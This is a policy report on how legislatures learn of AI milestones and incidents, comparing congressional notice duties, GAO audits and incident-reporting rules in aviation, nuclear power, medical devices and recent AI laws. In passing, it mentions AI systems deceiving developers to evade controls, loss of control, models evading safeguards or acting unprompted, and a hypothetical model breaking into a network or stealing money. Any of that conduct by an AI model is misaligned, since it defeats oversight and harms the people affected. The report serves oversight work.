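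A cost threshold is a poor trigger for AI because replacing one model with another may cost very little and still change what an office can do. The 2006 fix is easier to apply to AI, because officials can reset a measure of an AI system's ability just as they once reset a cost estimate.

### Secret notice to a few legislators

For covert action, meaning a secret attempt to influence events abroad without acknowledging the US role, the trigger is a written finding the president must sign, stating that the action supports foreign policy and is important to national security. The president must then notify the House and Senate intelligence committees as soon as possible and before the action begins. In extraordinary circumstances, the president can limit the notice to the Gang of Eight, made up of the top members from each party on the two committees and the party leaders of both chambers. A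 president who gives no advance notice must inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay. The president must also give notice of any significant change to an approved action, but the committees cannot veto the action or the change.

Officials have sometimes met the duty in form only. In March 1984, CIA Director William Casey mentioned the mining of Nicaraguan harbors to the Senate committee in a single sentence of a long briefing. The chairman, Barry Goldwater, did not realize until the next month that the CIA was responsible, and wrote Casey a furious letter. A duty to brief does little to define how much an official must explain, and meeting it does not show that legislators have understood.

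In January 1986 President Reagan signed a finding that authorized secret arms sales to Iran and ordered the CIA director not to tell Congress. Legislators learned of the sales in November, after a Lebanese magazine reported them. The Justice Department then argued that the law's requirement of "timely" notice to Congress left the timing almost entirely to the president. In 1991 Congress tightened the rules on written findings but kept the word "timely" in the law.

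Briefing very few legislators creates another problem, because they may be unable to judge a program without their staff. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller attended a restricted briefing on a surveillance program. The program was not a covert action, but Congress was told about it in the same narrow way. Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not judge the program because he was not allowed to consult his staff. The CIA also limited briefings on its detention program. It used harsh interrogation methods in August 2002, told the Senate committee's two leaders in September, and did not brief the full committee until September 6, 2006, the day President Bush publicly acknowledged the program.

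Restricted briefings would work even worse for AI, since few members of Congress can judge a technical claim about a model without expert help. A 2010 reform offers a partial remedy by requiring that every member of the two intelligence committees get a general description of the finding when notice goes only to the Gang of Eight. After 180 days, the president must either give them all access to the finding or explain again why not.

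### Notice with time to object

Since 1976 the executive branch has had to notify Congress 30 days before it approves a major arms sale, or 15 days for NATO members and some other allies. Congress can pass a joint resolution to block the sale, but the president can veto the resolution. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, counts about 300 such resolutions, none of which has stopped a sale.

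Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, thinks the waiting period is mainly a backstop and that Congress has most of its influence earlier. The State Department informally tells the responsible committees about a sale, typically 20 to 40 days before the formal notice. Committee staff then ask for classified briefings and examine who will use the weapons. If a committee's chair or senior minority member objects, the department usually holds back the formal notice until the two sides have negotiated. This lets officials avoid a public fight that could offend the buyer and lets legislators influence the sale without a vote.

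No law enforces this custom. In February 2025 the Trump administration sent Congress formal notice of $8 billion in arms sales to Israel despite a committee's objection. In 2019 the first Trump administration bypassed congressional review of sales to Saudi Arabia altogether by declaring an emergency.

The AI OVERWATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved 42 to 2 in January 2026, would apply the arms-sales procedure to advanced AI chips. The Commerce Department would have to notify two committees at least 30 days before licensing the export of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China, Russia, Iran and several other countries, or 60 days during the summer recess. Congress could block the sale by joint resolution. The bill would ban exports of more powerful chips to those countries outright. In March 2026, the bill still had to pass both chambers and get past a possible veto.

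Khawam doubts that the custom of informal consultation would carry over, because the administration opposes the policy behind the bill. Without that consultation, committees would have 30 days to evaluate a complicated sale they had not heard about.

These procedures differ most in what happens when Congress does nothing.

| Procedure | Result if Congress does nothing | How to stop the activity |
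|---|---|---|
| Covert-action notice | The action goes ahead | Persuade the president or pass a law cutting off the money |
| Arms-sale notice | The sale goes ahead after the waiting period | Negotiate beforehand or pass a joint resolution, probably over a veto |
| Critical Nunn-McCurdy breach | The program ends unless the secretary certifies it | The secretary declines to certify |
| POGO's proposal for critical breaches | The program ends | Congress withholds its approval |

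POGO's proposal would give legislators the most power, but they would have to vote on every program with a critical cost breach, including those they would be happy to continue. The Nunn-McCurdy certification takes less of their time, but it leaves the decision with the department that let costs grow.

A waiting period does more harm when the technology changes quickly. An office that had to wait 30 days before each new version of a model would be running outdated software for much of the year. Its managers would also have a reason to combine small changes into one update, which would give the committee more to review in the same 30 days. The delay is easier to justify before a step that is hard to reverse, such as sending chips or a copy of a model's weights to another country. If an office starts using a new model to summarize documents, it can switch back the next day, so prompt notice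 is probably enough.

### What the defense acts require

Congress has built up its notices on autonomous weapons over three years. They concern Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves. The directive calls for designs that let commanders and operators use "appropriate levels of human judgment", and normally requires senior officials to approve such a weapon before formal development and again before its use in operations. Congress added the following duties:

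- The act for fiscal 2024 requires a briefing to the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive.
- The act for fiscal 2025 requires a yearly report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, including any that received a waiver.
- Section 1061 of the act for fiscal 2026 requires written notice within 30 days when the department waives the directive's review. The notice must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex, and must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and how long officials expect it to last.

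These duties work well together because committees can compare the yearly report with the individual notices. Basumallik and colleagues still see a gap, since the department can waive the review for an "urgent military need" and section 1061 does not require another notice if the waiver lasts longer than expected. They suggest requiring one, plus regular updates on waivers with no end date.

The oldest of these duties may already have been triggered. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the department 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive. If it met that deadline, it had to brief the defense committees by October 3.

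The 2026 act also set deadlines for several new Pentagon bodies and products.

| Duty | Deadline | Notice to Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Set up the AI Futures Steering Committee (section 1535) | April 1, 2026 | None |
| Set up a task force on AI "sandboxes", isolated systems for training and experiments (section 1534) | April 1, 2026 | Briefing on its goals by August 1 |
| Set up the AI assessment team (section 1533) | June 1, 2026 | Briefing within 30 days |
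| Report progress on AI security rules for contractors (section 1513) | June 16, 2026 | The update itself |
| Steering committee's findings (section 1535) | January 31, 2027 | The report itself |
| Assessment framework (section 1533) | June 1, 2027 | Briefing within 30 days |
| Assessments of major AI systems (section 1533) | January 1, 2028 | Briefing within 30 days |

The public has little way of knowing which of the 2026 deadlines the department met. As of June 30, 2026, three months after the steering committee's deadline, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign that the committee existed. They don't treat this as proof of a problem, because the act does not require the department to announce the committee's creation or first meeting. The other duties in the table produce notices to the defense committees rather than public announcements, so members of those committees may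 know more than outsiders.

The steering committee has the broadest assignment of the new bodies. It must propose policy for advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work. It must also forecast how the technology will develop and assess what US adversaries are doing with it. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, but it has no staff or budget and must meet only once every three months. Basumallik and colleagues calculate that it might meet three or four times before its report is due. It then continues for 11 months without having to produce anything more. They recommend that Congress consider requiring briefings like those in section 1533 for similar bodies.

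The section 1533 briefings are also limited because their triggers are mostly administrative steps, such as forming a team or finishing a framework. A failed test or a sudden jump in what models could do would not trigger one. The June memorandum also told the department to revise its purchasing process within 120 days, by early October 2026, so that it could bring in the newest models quickly. That deadline falls eight months before the assessment framework is due. A committee that relied on the section 1533 milestones would learn that the team existed, then might hear nothing more for nearly a year while the department changed how it bought the models the team was supposed to assess.

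The section also defines a "major" AI system as one with at least 500 users a year in the department. It excludes systems that the department uses only for research, development or testing. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems might have few users. A program that helps a small group of planners choose targets could matter far more than an office assistant with 50,000 users, but the act requires an assessment only of the assistant.

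### What GAO found between the milestones

In October 2026 GAO published an audit (GAO-27-107837) of how the department carries out Responsible AI, its term for its ethical principles for AI and the tools, staff and procedures meant to put them into practice. A 2022 plan divided the work into 64 lines of effort and gave the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the central role.

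By April 2026, 29 of the 64 efforts were still incomplete. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that only three of the ten authorized Responsible AI positions were filled in February 2026, and that the council coordinating the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told the auditors that other priorities, including guidance on generative AI, had kept them from organizing meetings.

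According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), officials in four parts of the department had problems during the gap that they thought the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for instance, struggled to learn from other services' practices while it built its own oversight structure. The council now meets again, but it has no charter specifying how often it must meet.

GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that four of the ten said their project had no requirements matching the Responsible AI principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment. GAO warns that ten projects can't represent the whole department, which reported 378 AI uses in February 2026 and probably has more.

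Congress would have learned little of this from milestone briefings like those in section 1533. If a similar law had existed when the department created the council in May 2021, officials would have told Congress by the end of June that it had been set up. They would have had nothing further to report when the council stopped meeting, because it had not reached a new stage. If officials had also briefed Congress after each completed effort, they would have given 35 briefings by April 2026, none of them about the 29 unfinished efforts.

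Two other triggers would have worked better. One would have required notice whenever the council went three months without a meeting. Even if the council last met in 2024 on December 31, the department would have owed the committees a notice by the end of April 2025, more than 17 months before GAO published its findings. With that notice, members could have asked about the council by name at a House hearing on the Pentagon's AI work the next month, where Representative Don Bacon raised a concern about accountability.

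The law could also have required notice of a reorganization. In August 2025 the department moved the AI office, which had reported to the deputy secretary, under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. A briefing due that September would have let legislators ask what would happen to the seven vacancies. Officials later told GAO they were unlikely to fill them during the restructuring.

The audit gave a fuller picture than any of these notices could, but it took more than two years. A Senate committee asked for it in 2024, and the auditors worked from September 2024 to October 2026. They conducted their survey from June to August 2025, partly while the council was still inactive, and published the results 14 months later, when the staffing figure was eight months old.

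Congress could ask GAO to notify the committees before its final report, within 30 days of confirming that a required body has stopped working. Inspectors general similarly report flagrant problems before they finish an audit. GAO would have to be confident of this, but checking whether a council has met is quicker than judging the quality of its work.

The DoD Inspector General had already reported in 2024 that two documents meant to define the AI office's role were still drafts that June, and warned that the rest of the department therefore lacked a clear idea of the office's responsibilities. The report came out around the time the council stopped meeting, and a legislator who read it would have had good reason to ask how the office was coordinating everyone else's work.

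### The 2027 defense bill

The briefing duties for fiscal 2027 were still proposals in the autumn of 2026. In October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared a bill passed by the full House with one from the Senate Armed Services Committee. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page has the House bill but no text agreed by both chambers.

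The House version would give the department a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons and would require procedures for identifying the commander responsible for each use of force. The Senate version sets out the policy in much more detail but does not mention the existing waiver process. If the final act replaced that process without creating an equivalent, the department might no longer have to send notices under section 1061, because there would be no waivers to report. The bills also contain proposals for reporting AI incidents inside the department.

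Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, finds that the Senate version adds many reporting requirements and limits officials' travel until they meet set objectives. A travel limit works somewhat like the conditions Congress puts on a program's money, but it penalizes the responsible officials and the program can continue. It could be a useful penalty for a late briefing, since cutting off a program's funds is often too drastic for Congress to threaten seriously.

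More briefings would add to the many reports the department already owes Congress. Congress required about 1,400 reports from the department in 2020, up from 500 in 2000, according to GAO data cited by Fortune (2026). If each came once that year, congressional staff received about 27 a week. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, described using AI to draft a yearly report to Congress that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time.

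Faster drafting can make reports more current, but it may also make them weaker evidence that the officials who send them know the program. When staff spent 200 hours on a report, at least somebody had gone through the files. An official who signs an AI draft may know little more about the program than the legislator who receives it. A live briefing helps because members can ask questions that the draft does not answer.

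### Writing a milestone for AI

There is no agreed formula for measuring a change in AI, as there is for calculating a cost breach. A legislature can instead define a milestone by a test result, a new use, a new permission or the scale of deployment, though each definition leaves room for evasion.

**Test results** are the closest equivalent to a cost threshold and can fail in the same way. Suppose a briefing is due when a new model scores at least 15% higher on a set test than the model it replaces. An office that installs eight models in a year, each scoring 10% higher than the last, would never owe a briefing, even though the final model scores more than twice as high as the original. The law can prevent this by also comparing each model with a fixed original, as Congress did with weapons costs. An office can also delay a test or run it under conditions that produce a low score. The law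 should set a date for each test, require notice if the office misses it, and let an outside team repeat some of the tests.

**New uses** are easier for legislators to understand. A law might require notice the first time a command uses AI to rank targets. Officials could avoid giving notice by calling the system a pilot or saying that it only advises a human decision-maker. The exclusion for testing in section 1533 allows similar avoidance, because an office can keep a system officially in testing while its staff rely on it every day. A better definition would count a system as in use once real decisions depend on its output, whatever stage of development the office assigns it.

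**Permissions** usually leave better records. Someone has to authorize an AI system to enter a network, spend money or fire a weapon without asking first, and an auditor can compare that authorization with the system's settings. Section 1061 already uses this type of trigger, since a waiver is a kind of permission. An office could avoid reporting new permissions by granting very broad ones at the start. It could also keep a human approval step on paper while the reviewer approves everything within seconds. To detect such rushed approvals, the notice would have to include how many of the system's proposals people reviewed, how many they rejected and how long they spent on each decision. Committees would need the review times because a low rejection rate might mean only that the system is good.

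**Scale** is easy to measure by counting users, but an office can stay under the threshold by splitting them among several systems. An office with four separate systems, each serving 450 people, has 1,800 users but no major system under the 500-user definition. Counting everyone who uses the same underlying model, through any product, would close that loophole. User counts are also becoming a weaker measure of scale because one employee can direct many AI agents at once. A threshold based on the number of actions a system takes would cover such cases, and 500 users could remain as an alternative trigger.

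Companies can also design products to fit a definition, as Nvidia did when it built its H20 chip to fall below earlier export limits. To prevent a repeat, the AI OVERWATCH Act sets a lower limit for any chip first sold after January 1, 2026, so a new chip that would have qualified for review under the older limit is banned instead. The same approach could work for AI models in government. Systems already in service would keep the existing threshold, and new ones would need a briefing at a lower level of ability or a smaller number of users. However, an office might keep an old and less reliable system to avoid the briefing.

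Whichever definition legislators choose, a committee that receives no report won't know whether nothing happened or officials decided that an event fell just outside the definition. The committee could require a one-page statement each quarter, signed by a named official, that the program has reached no milestone since the previous statement. The statement should list the models in use, any tests the office missed and any waivers still in force. It would take little time to write, and if an auditor later found an unreported milestone, the committee would know whom to question.

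## Incident reporting in aviation, nuclear power, medicine and AI

A program can fail badly in a year when it reaches no milestone. Incident reports are meant to cover such cases because they are due whenever a defined kind of failure or near miss occurs. Laws requiring such reports for AI date from 2024 or later, so they have almost no record yet, but aviation, nuclear power and medical devices have about 40 to 50 years of experience with incident reporting.

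### The parts of a reporting rule

Anyone who writes such a rule has to settle eight things:

- what counts as an incident, and whether a near miss does;
- when the clock starts, which can be when the failure occurs, when someone discovers it or when someone concludes that it matters;
- how long the reporter then has;
- who receives the report;
- who else may read it;
- what protection the reporter gets;
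- what has to happen next, such as an investigation or a repair;
- whether legislators ever see the report, and in what form.

The event that starts a reporting deadline can matter more than the deadline's length. Suppose someone steals a copy of a model's weights on March 1. The developer's monitoring software flags an odd transfer on April 10, engineers confirm the theft on April 20, and lawyers conclude on May 5 that it meets the legal definition of an incident. A 15-day limit that runs from the first warning expires on April 25. A 72-hour limit that runs from the lawyers' conclusion expires on May 8, 13 days later.

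Developers cannot rely on automatic monitoring alone to trigger reporting deadlines. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites research on generative AI cloud services in which people rather than monitoring software reported 38.3% of incidents.

### Aviation and the protected confession

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its way to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and barely cleared the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but it had no established way to warn TWA's.

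The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting program in 1975 and transferred it to NASA the next year because pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send reports to the resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes the names before it analyzes a report.

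Because reporting is voluntary, the system encourages it by protecting people who file. The FAA may not use a report as evidence against the person who filed it. If a pilot broke a rule unintentionally, the FAA can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension as long as the pilot filed within 10 days and has had no violation in the previous five years. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Airlines and other operators must notify the National Transportation Safety Board of an accident immediately, and the board names the airline in its published findings.

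NASA has received more than two million aviation safety reports, recently around 100,000 a year, and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. It warns against using the reports to estimate how common a problem is. A pilot who fears a penalty has more reason to file than one who doesn't, and a rise in reports may only mean that more people know about the program.

An airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in January 2025, killing 67 people. The FAA had access to data showing a pattern of close encounters there but had not acted on it. Investigators found records of 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when an airliner and a helicopter near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. Committee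 staff could have searched NASA's public database for reports about the airport, but no rule requires anyone to alert them to such a pattern.

### Nuclear power: a fast public notice and a slow list for Congress

The operator of an American nuclear power plant must telephone the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) within one hour of declaring an emergency, and within four or eight hours of various lesser events. The operator must also file a written report on many events within 60 days of discovering them. The NRC posts several hundred event notices a year on its website, including some from hospitals and companies that use radioactive material. Most appear within days, and they give the name of the plant or the type of user.

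The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to report "abnormal occurrences" to Congress. These are unplanned events that the commission judges significant for public health or safety. For each one, the commission must give the date, place, probable consequences, cause and any steps taken to prevent a repeat. It must also publish the basic facts within 15 days of learning of the event, as widely as is reasonably possible. The reports to Congress were originally quarterly but have been annual since the 1990s. A typical report lists between a handful and two dozen events, most of which involve patients who received the wrong dose of radiation rather than reactor problems.

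The annual list covers a fiscal year ending September 30 and usually appears the following spring or summer, so an event from the first week of the fiscal year can be 18 months old or more when the list arrives. This does little harm, because a legislator who wants to know sooner can read the notices. The list is a permanent record of each event's place, cause and remedy, so a committee can check years later whether the remedy lasted.

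Incident reporting depends on someone learning from each report. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. Engineers at the company that designed the reactor described the danger in internal memos, but no clear warning reached the operators of similar plants. Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Operators made the same mistake, and part of the reactor core melted. The NRC then created an office to analyze operating experience, and the industry founded an institute that confidentially shares lessons and inspection results among operators.

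Davis-Besse also shows how a regulator can miss a serious hazard when an operator misleads it. In 2001 the NRC suspected cracks in the reactor lids of several plants, and Davis-Besse's operator persuaded it to allow a later inspection. In March 2002, workers found that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a thin steel liner to hold in the coolant. The company later paid $28 million to settle a criminal case over false statements to the NRC. Signs of the corrosion had also been available to the NRC's own inspectors, at least two of whom are based at each plant.

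Nuclear reporting therefore relies on precise triggers, public notices, resident inspectors and penalties that companies notice. Even with these, the NRC nearly missed the most dangerous fault of the period because the operator didn't examine the lid properly and gave a false account of its condition.

### Medical devices: a legal duty that few people met

American medical device manufacturers have had to report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) since 1984. They must report a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that could cause either if it happened again, within 30 days of learning of it. The deadline is five working days if the event calls for urgent action to prevent serious harm to the public.

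Two years after the duty began, GAO asked hospitals about the device problems they had experienced and found that fewer than 1% had reached the FDA (*Early Warning of Problems Is Hampered by Severe Underreporting*, 1986). The more serious the problem, the less likely the FDA was to hear of it. Reports were lost at every step, since a nurse had to connect the harm with the device, the hospital had to tell the manufacturer, and the manufacturer had to decide that the event was reportable. Congress responded in 1990 by requiring hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries themselves.

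The FDA now receives over two million reports a year, but the growth in reports has not made the system reliable. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration* (Everhart et al., 2025) examined about 4.4 million manufacturers' reports from 2019 to 2022. About 71% arrived within 30 days, 4.5% took between one and six months, and 9% took longer than six months. Most of the rest had missing or invalid dates, so nobody can tell whether they were late. Three companies accounted for more than half of the late reports.

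Merging incident reports into summaries also hid problems. For years the FDA let some manufacturers send summaries of familiar malfunctions to a database that the public could not see. *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused by Scores of Medical Devices* (Jewett 2019), an investigation for Kaiser Health News, found that in 2016 the public database held 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, while the hidden one held nearly 10,000. A surgeon or committee aide who searched the public database would have thought the staplers far safer than the FDA had reason to believe. The FDA closed the program in 2019 and released 5.7 million old reports.

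Some harms produced no reports until a patient complained in public. The power morcellator, which cuts up tissue so that a surgeon can remove it through a small opening, can spread an undetected cancer. American hospitals had used power morcellators since the early 1990s, but GAO found in 2017 that the FDA received no report of this harm before December 2013, when one patient's case was drawing attention in the press. The FDA received 285 reports over the next three years. Doctors had known of the risk in principle, so the reports were missing largely because nobody thought of a spreading cancer as a device failure.

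Fewer hospitals would have missed that connection if the rule had covered outcomes as well as faults. The problem is worse with AI, because a surgeon's notes at least show that a morcellator was used, while there may be no record that a model contributed to a harm.

### The AI rules compared

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended reporting systems of this kind for AI in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor had requested. They argued that no safety policy can prevent every bad outcome, and that reports from actual use would show which problems existing regulators could already handle. California then passed SB 53 in September 2025, and other legislatures have enacted or proposed similar reporting duties.

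| Rule | Status | What counts | Deadline | First recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which require actual harm | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, the police or another suitable authority |
| New York, RAISE Act | In force from January 1, 2027 | The same four kinds | 72 hours from a finding or a reasonable belief that an incident occurred; 24 hours in the same emergencies | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
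| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Tied to high-risk rules that start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights duties | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | National regulators; the EU's AI Office for some systems |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Applied since August 2025 | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | The AI Office |
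| House proposal for the Pentagon, 2027 defense bill | Not final in mid-October 2026 | Harm or foreseeable harm, operation outside approved limits, or materially worse performance | None in the published summary | An official the Secretary of Defense chooses |
| Banks–Gillibrand bill | Introduced in the Senate in 2026 | Security incidents such as theft of weights; material vulnerabilities and worrying behavior | 72 hours; 7 days after discovering that the problem is material | The Pentagon |

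California and New York define a critical safety incident in nearly the same words. AGORA's copy of the California statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines it as theft or misuse of a frontier model's weights that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, or a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

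The states differ more on when the deadline starts to run. SB 53 counts its 15 days from the discovery of the incident, although an analysis for the California Assembly describes them as running from the incident itself. New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the final text of the RAISE Act, starts the 72 hours when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, even if it has not finished its own review. In the example of the stolen weights, if the theft led to an injury, the developer would probably have to report it by April 23, three days after the engineers confirmed the theft. A company in California could argue that it had not discovered a "critical safety incident" until its lawyers concluded that one had occurred, which would give it until May 20.

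New York also keeps more control over routine updates. Both states ask large developers to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk from internally used models, normally every three months. A developer in California can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the state in writing, but in New York the new office has to agree to the change. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

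### When the European duties start

In July 2026, the EU amended the act and postponed its rules for "high-risk" AI systems. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provisions that the amendment did not postpone began to apply on August 2, 2026. Article 73 appears to be among them, but it covers only high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, gives the new dates for those systems as December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring, education and biometrics, and August 2, 2028, for AI inside products that already have safety rules. Providers will therefore probably have little to report under Article 73 before December 2027.

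Since August 2, 2025, Article 55 has separately required companies whose general-purpose models pose what the act calls systemic risk to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets deadlines of two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as stolen weights, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the AI Office will also supervise systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and receive serious-incident reports on them.

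Article 73 is stronger than the American laws on what happens after a report. The provider must investigate, and until it has told the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the cause. The regulator then has seven days to take appropriate measures. In California and New York, a developer that learns more after its first report may file an amended one but does not have to, so a committee could have only the company's first, least informed account.

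### The two Pentagon proposals

In May 2026 a House Armed Services subcommittee proposed a single program through which the Pentagon would collect, track and correct AI incidents and vulnerabilities. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, notes that no such federal program exists. Service members, civilian employees and contractors at any level could use the proposed program. The proposal had not become law by mid-October, when Cooper and Burke compared the House and Senate defense bills.

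The House definition includes events that "could foreseeably" cause harm, so it covers near misses, which SB 53 mostly leaves out. It also covers any material drop in performance, so the number of reports could overwhelm the program. If each of the department's 378 reported AI uses had one such drop a week, the official in charge would receive nearly 20,000 reports a year. The FDA's experience suggests that proposals to merge the routine reports would soon follow.

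Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand have proposed a narrower reporting duty for companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth $100 million or more. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that the Secretary of Defense would have 180 days to write the regulations. Besides reporting incidents, the companies would have to disclose who has access to their models' weights, past cases of a model evading safeguards, and actions a model took unprompted. At least every 90 days, they would have to certify that their submissions were still accurate and complete.

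That certification may be more useful than the short deadlines. Like a signed statement that a program has reached no milestone, it makes clear what a lack of reports means and gives prosecutors or auditors a claim to test, as the operator's statements did at Davis-Besse. However, the seven-day limit starts only when a contractor discovers that a problem is "material", so the start date still depends on the company's own judgment.

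### What the definitions leave out

If a model broke into an outside company's network during a test but hurt nobody and did not deceive its developer, the event would fit none of the four kinds of incident in the California and New York laws, although most engineers would call it a serious warning. If a model stole $100 million in each of 12 unrelated incidents, the thefts would probably not qualify either, because the $1 billion threshold applies to a single incident. According to the California Assembly's analysis, legislators amended SB 53 before it passed to limit some of its categories to events that cause actual harm.

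*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarizes research that found the same gaps in SB 53 and the EU act. Neither law has a way to add up related incidents that are individually too small to report, a general duty to report near misses, or a faster procedure for irreversible harm. Sidhu and colleagues ask how to count one model's failure when it slightly harms many people or recurs in many separate products. The same failure would look like one minor problem or thousands of incidents, depending on whether a regulator counts it once or counts every victim.

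A narrow definition of an incident makes reporting duties clear. The nuclear rules work partly because operators can tell at once whether they must call the NRC. A developer with a clear list and few reports to write has less excuse for missing one, and a regulator with a small staff can read them all. But TWA 514 and Three Mile Island each followed a near miss that hurt nobody, and a rule limited to injuries would not cover either near miss. A legislature could keep the narrow mandatory list and add a protected voluntary channel for everything else, as American aviation does.

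Few countries have either. Schwab and colleagues looked at 20 jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the EU, and found that only 22% of their provisions on general-purpose AI were in binding law. Their incident-reporting duties mostly came from older rules on other subjects and fell on firms that use AI, not those that build the models. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries and concluded that fewer than 30% (at most seven) had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

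Where the law doesn't require companies to report incidents, legislators depend on the press. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 75 incidents involving self-driving vehicles in a public database built from news coverage. The reports came an average of 170 days after the events. Companies that test such vehicles on California's roads must report a collision to the state within 10 days. The state also knows how many miles the vehicles have driven, so it can calculate a collision rate. A count of news stories, by contrast, may rise because there are more vehicles or because reporters have become more interested.

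### Where the reports stop

None of the enacted AI rules requires companies to report anything to legislators. In California, the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general may forward individual reports to the Legislature, but must first give strong consideration to trade secrets, security and public safety. Otherwise the Legislature gets one report a year with anonymous, combined information about the incidents the office has reviewed. The first is due on January 1, 2027, according to the entry *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* in the state's register of agency reports.

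New York's first yearly report is due a year later. It will go to the governor, the majority and minority leaders of both chambers, and the chair and senior minority member of two technology committees. Naming the recipients is an improvement because at least those people will know whether the report arrived. Article 73 of the EU act does not require reports to the European Parliament or to national parliaments.

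The yearly schedule is slow. If a developer reports an incident in the first week of January 2027, the California Legislature may not learn of it until January 2028, and then without the company's name. The January timing is useful, though, because both states' legislatures convene that month and members will be drafting bills when the reports arrive.

Anonymity hampers legislators more than the delay does. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a combined report on two or three incidents will either identify the company by accident or leave out so much that nobody can learn from it. Without the company's name, members will not be able to ask the developer what it has fixed or check the next year whether it has failed again in the same way, as Congress can with the NRC's annual list.

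California's total may leave out some incidents. SB 53 allows the Office of Emergency Services to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of its own, even if that rule requires companies to report only to a federal agency such as the Pentagon. A developer could then comply with California law without reporting an incident to the state. New York avoids this problem by requiring companies that use the federal alternative to send its office a copy of their report at the same time.

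Congress is not entitled to any of these reports. A state office may pass them to federal agencies, but no federal statute requires frontier developers in general to report incidents to Congress. The reporting demand of October 2026 came from the White House, not Congress.

### Secrecy and candor

The case for keeping the reports from legislators rests mostly on aviation. Pilots tell NASA about their errors because they trust that nobody will use the reports against them. If every notice from an AI developer reached a committee, some would leak to the press, and company lawyers would begin writing the notices. Engineers would learn to describe near misses as routine bugs. A report may also explain how to defeat a safeguard that has not yet been repaired, or show a rival how a system works. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public-records laws for reasons like these.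 Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the page with the state's reporting portal, assures senders that their reports are confidential.

These are good reasons to protect voluntary reports of near misses, but weaker reasons to hide deaths. NASA protects individuals who report their own errors when nobody was hurt. After a crash, the airline must notify the government, and the public learns which airline it was. Nuclear operators keep telephoning incident reports to the NRC, even though it posts them within days, because reporting is mandatory and NRC inspectors work on site. The AI laws give mandatory reports from large companies the confidentiality that aviation gives a pilot's voluntary report, and they do not provide for the regulator to have inspectors at developers' offices.

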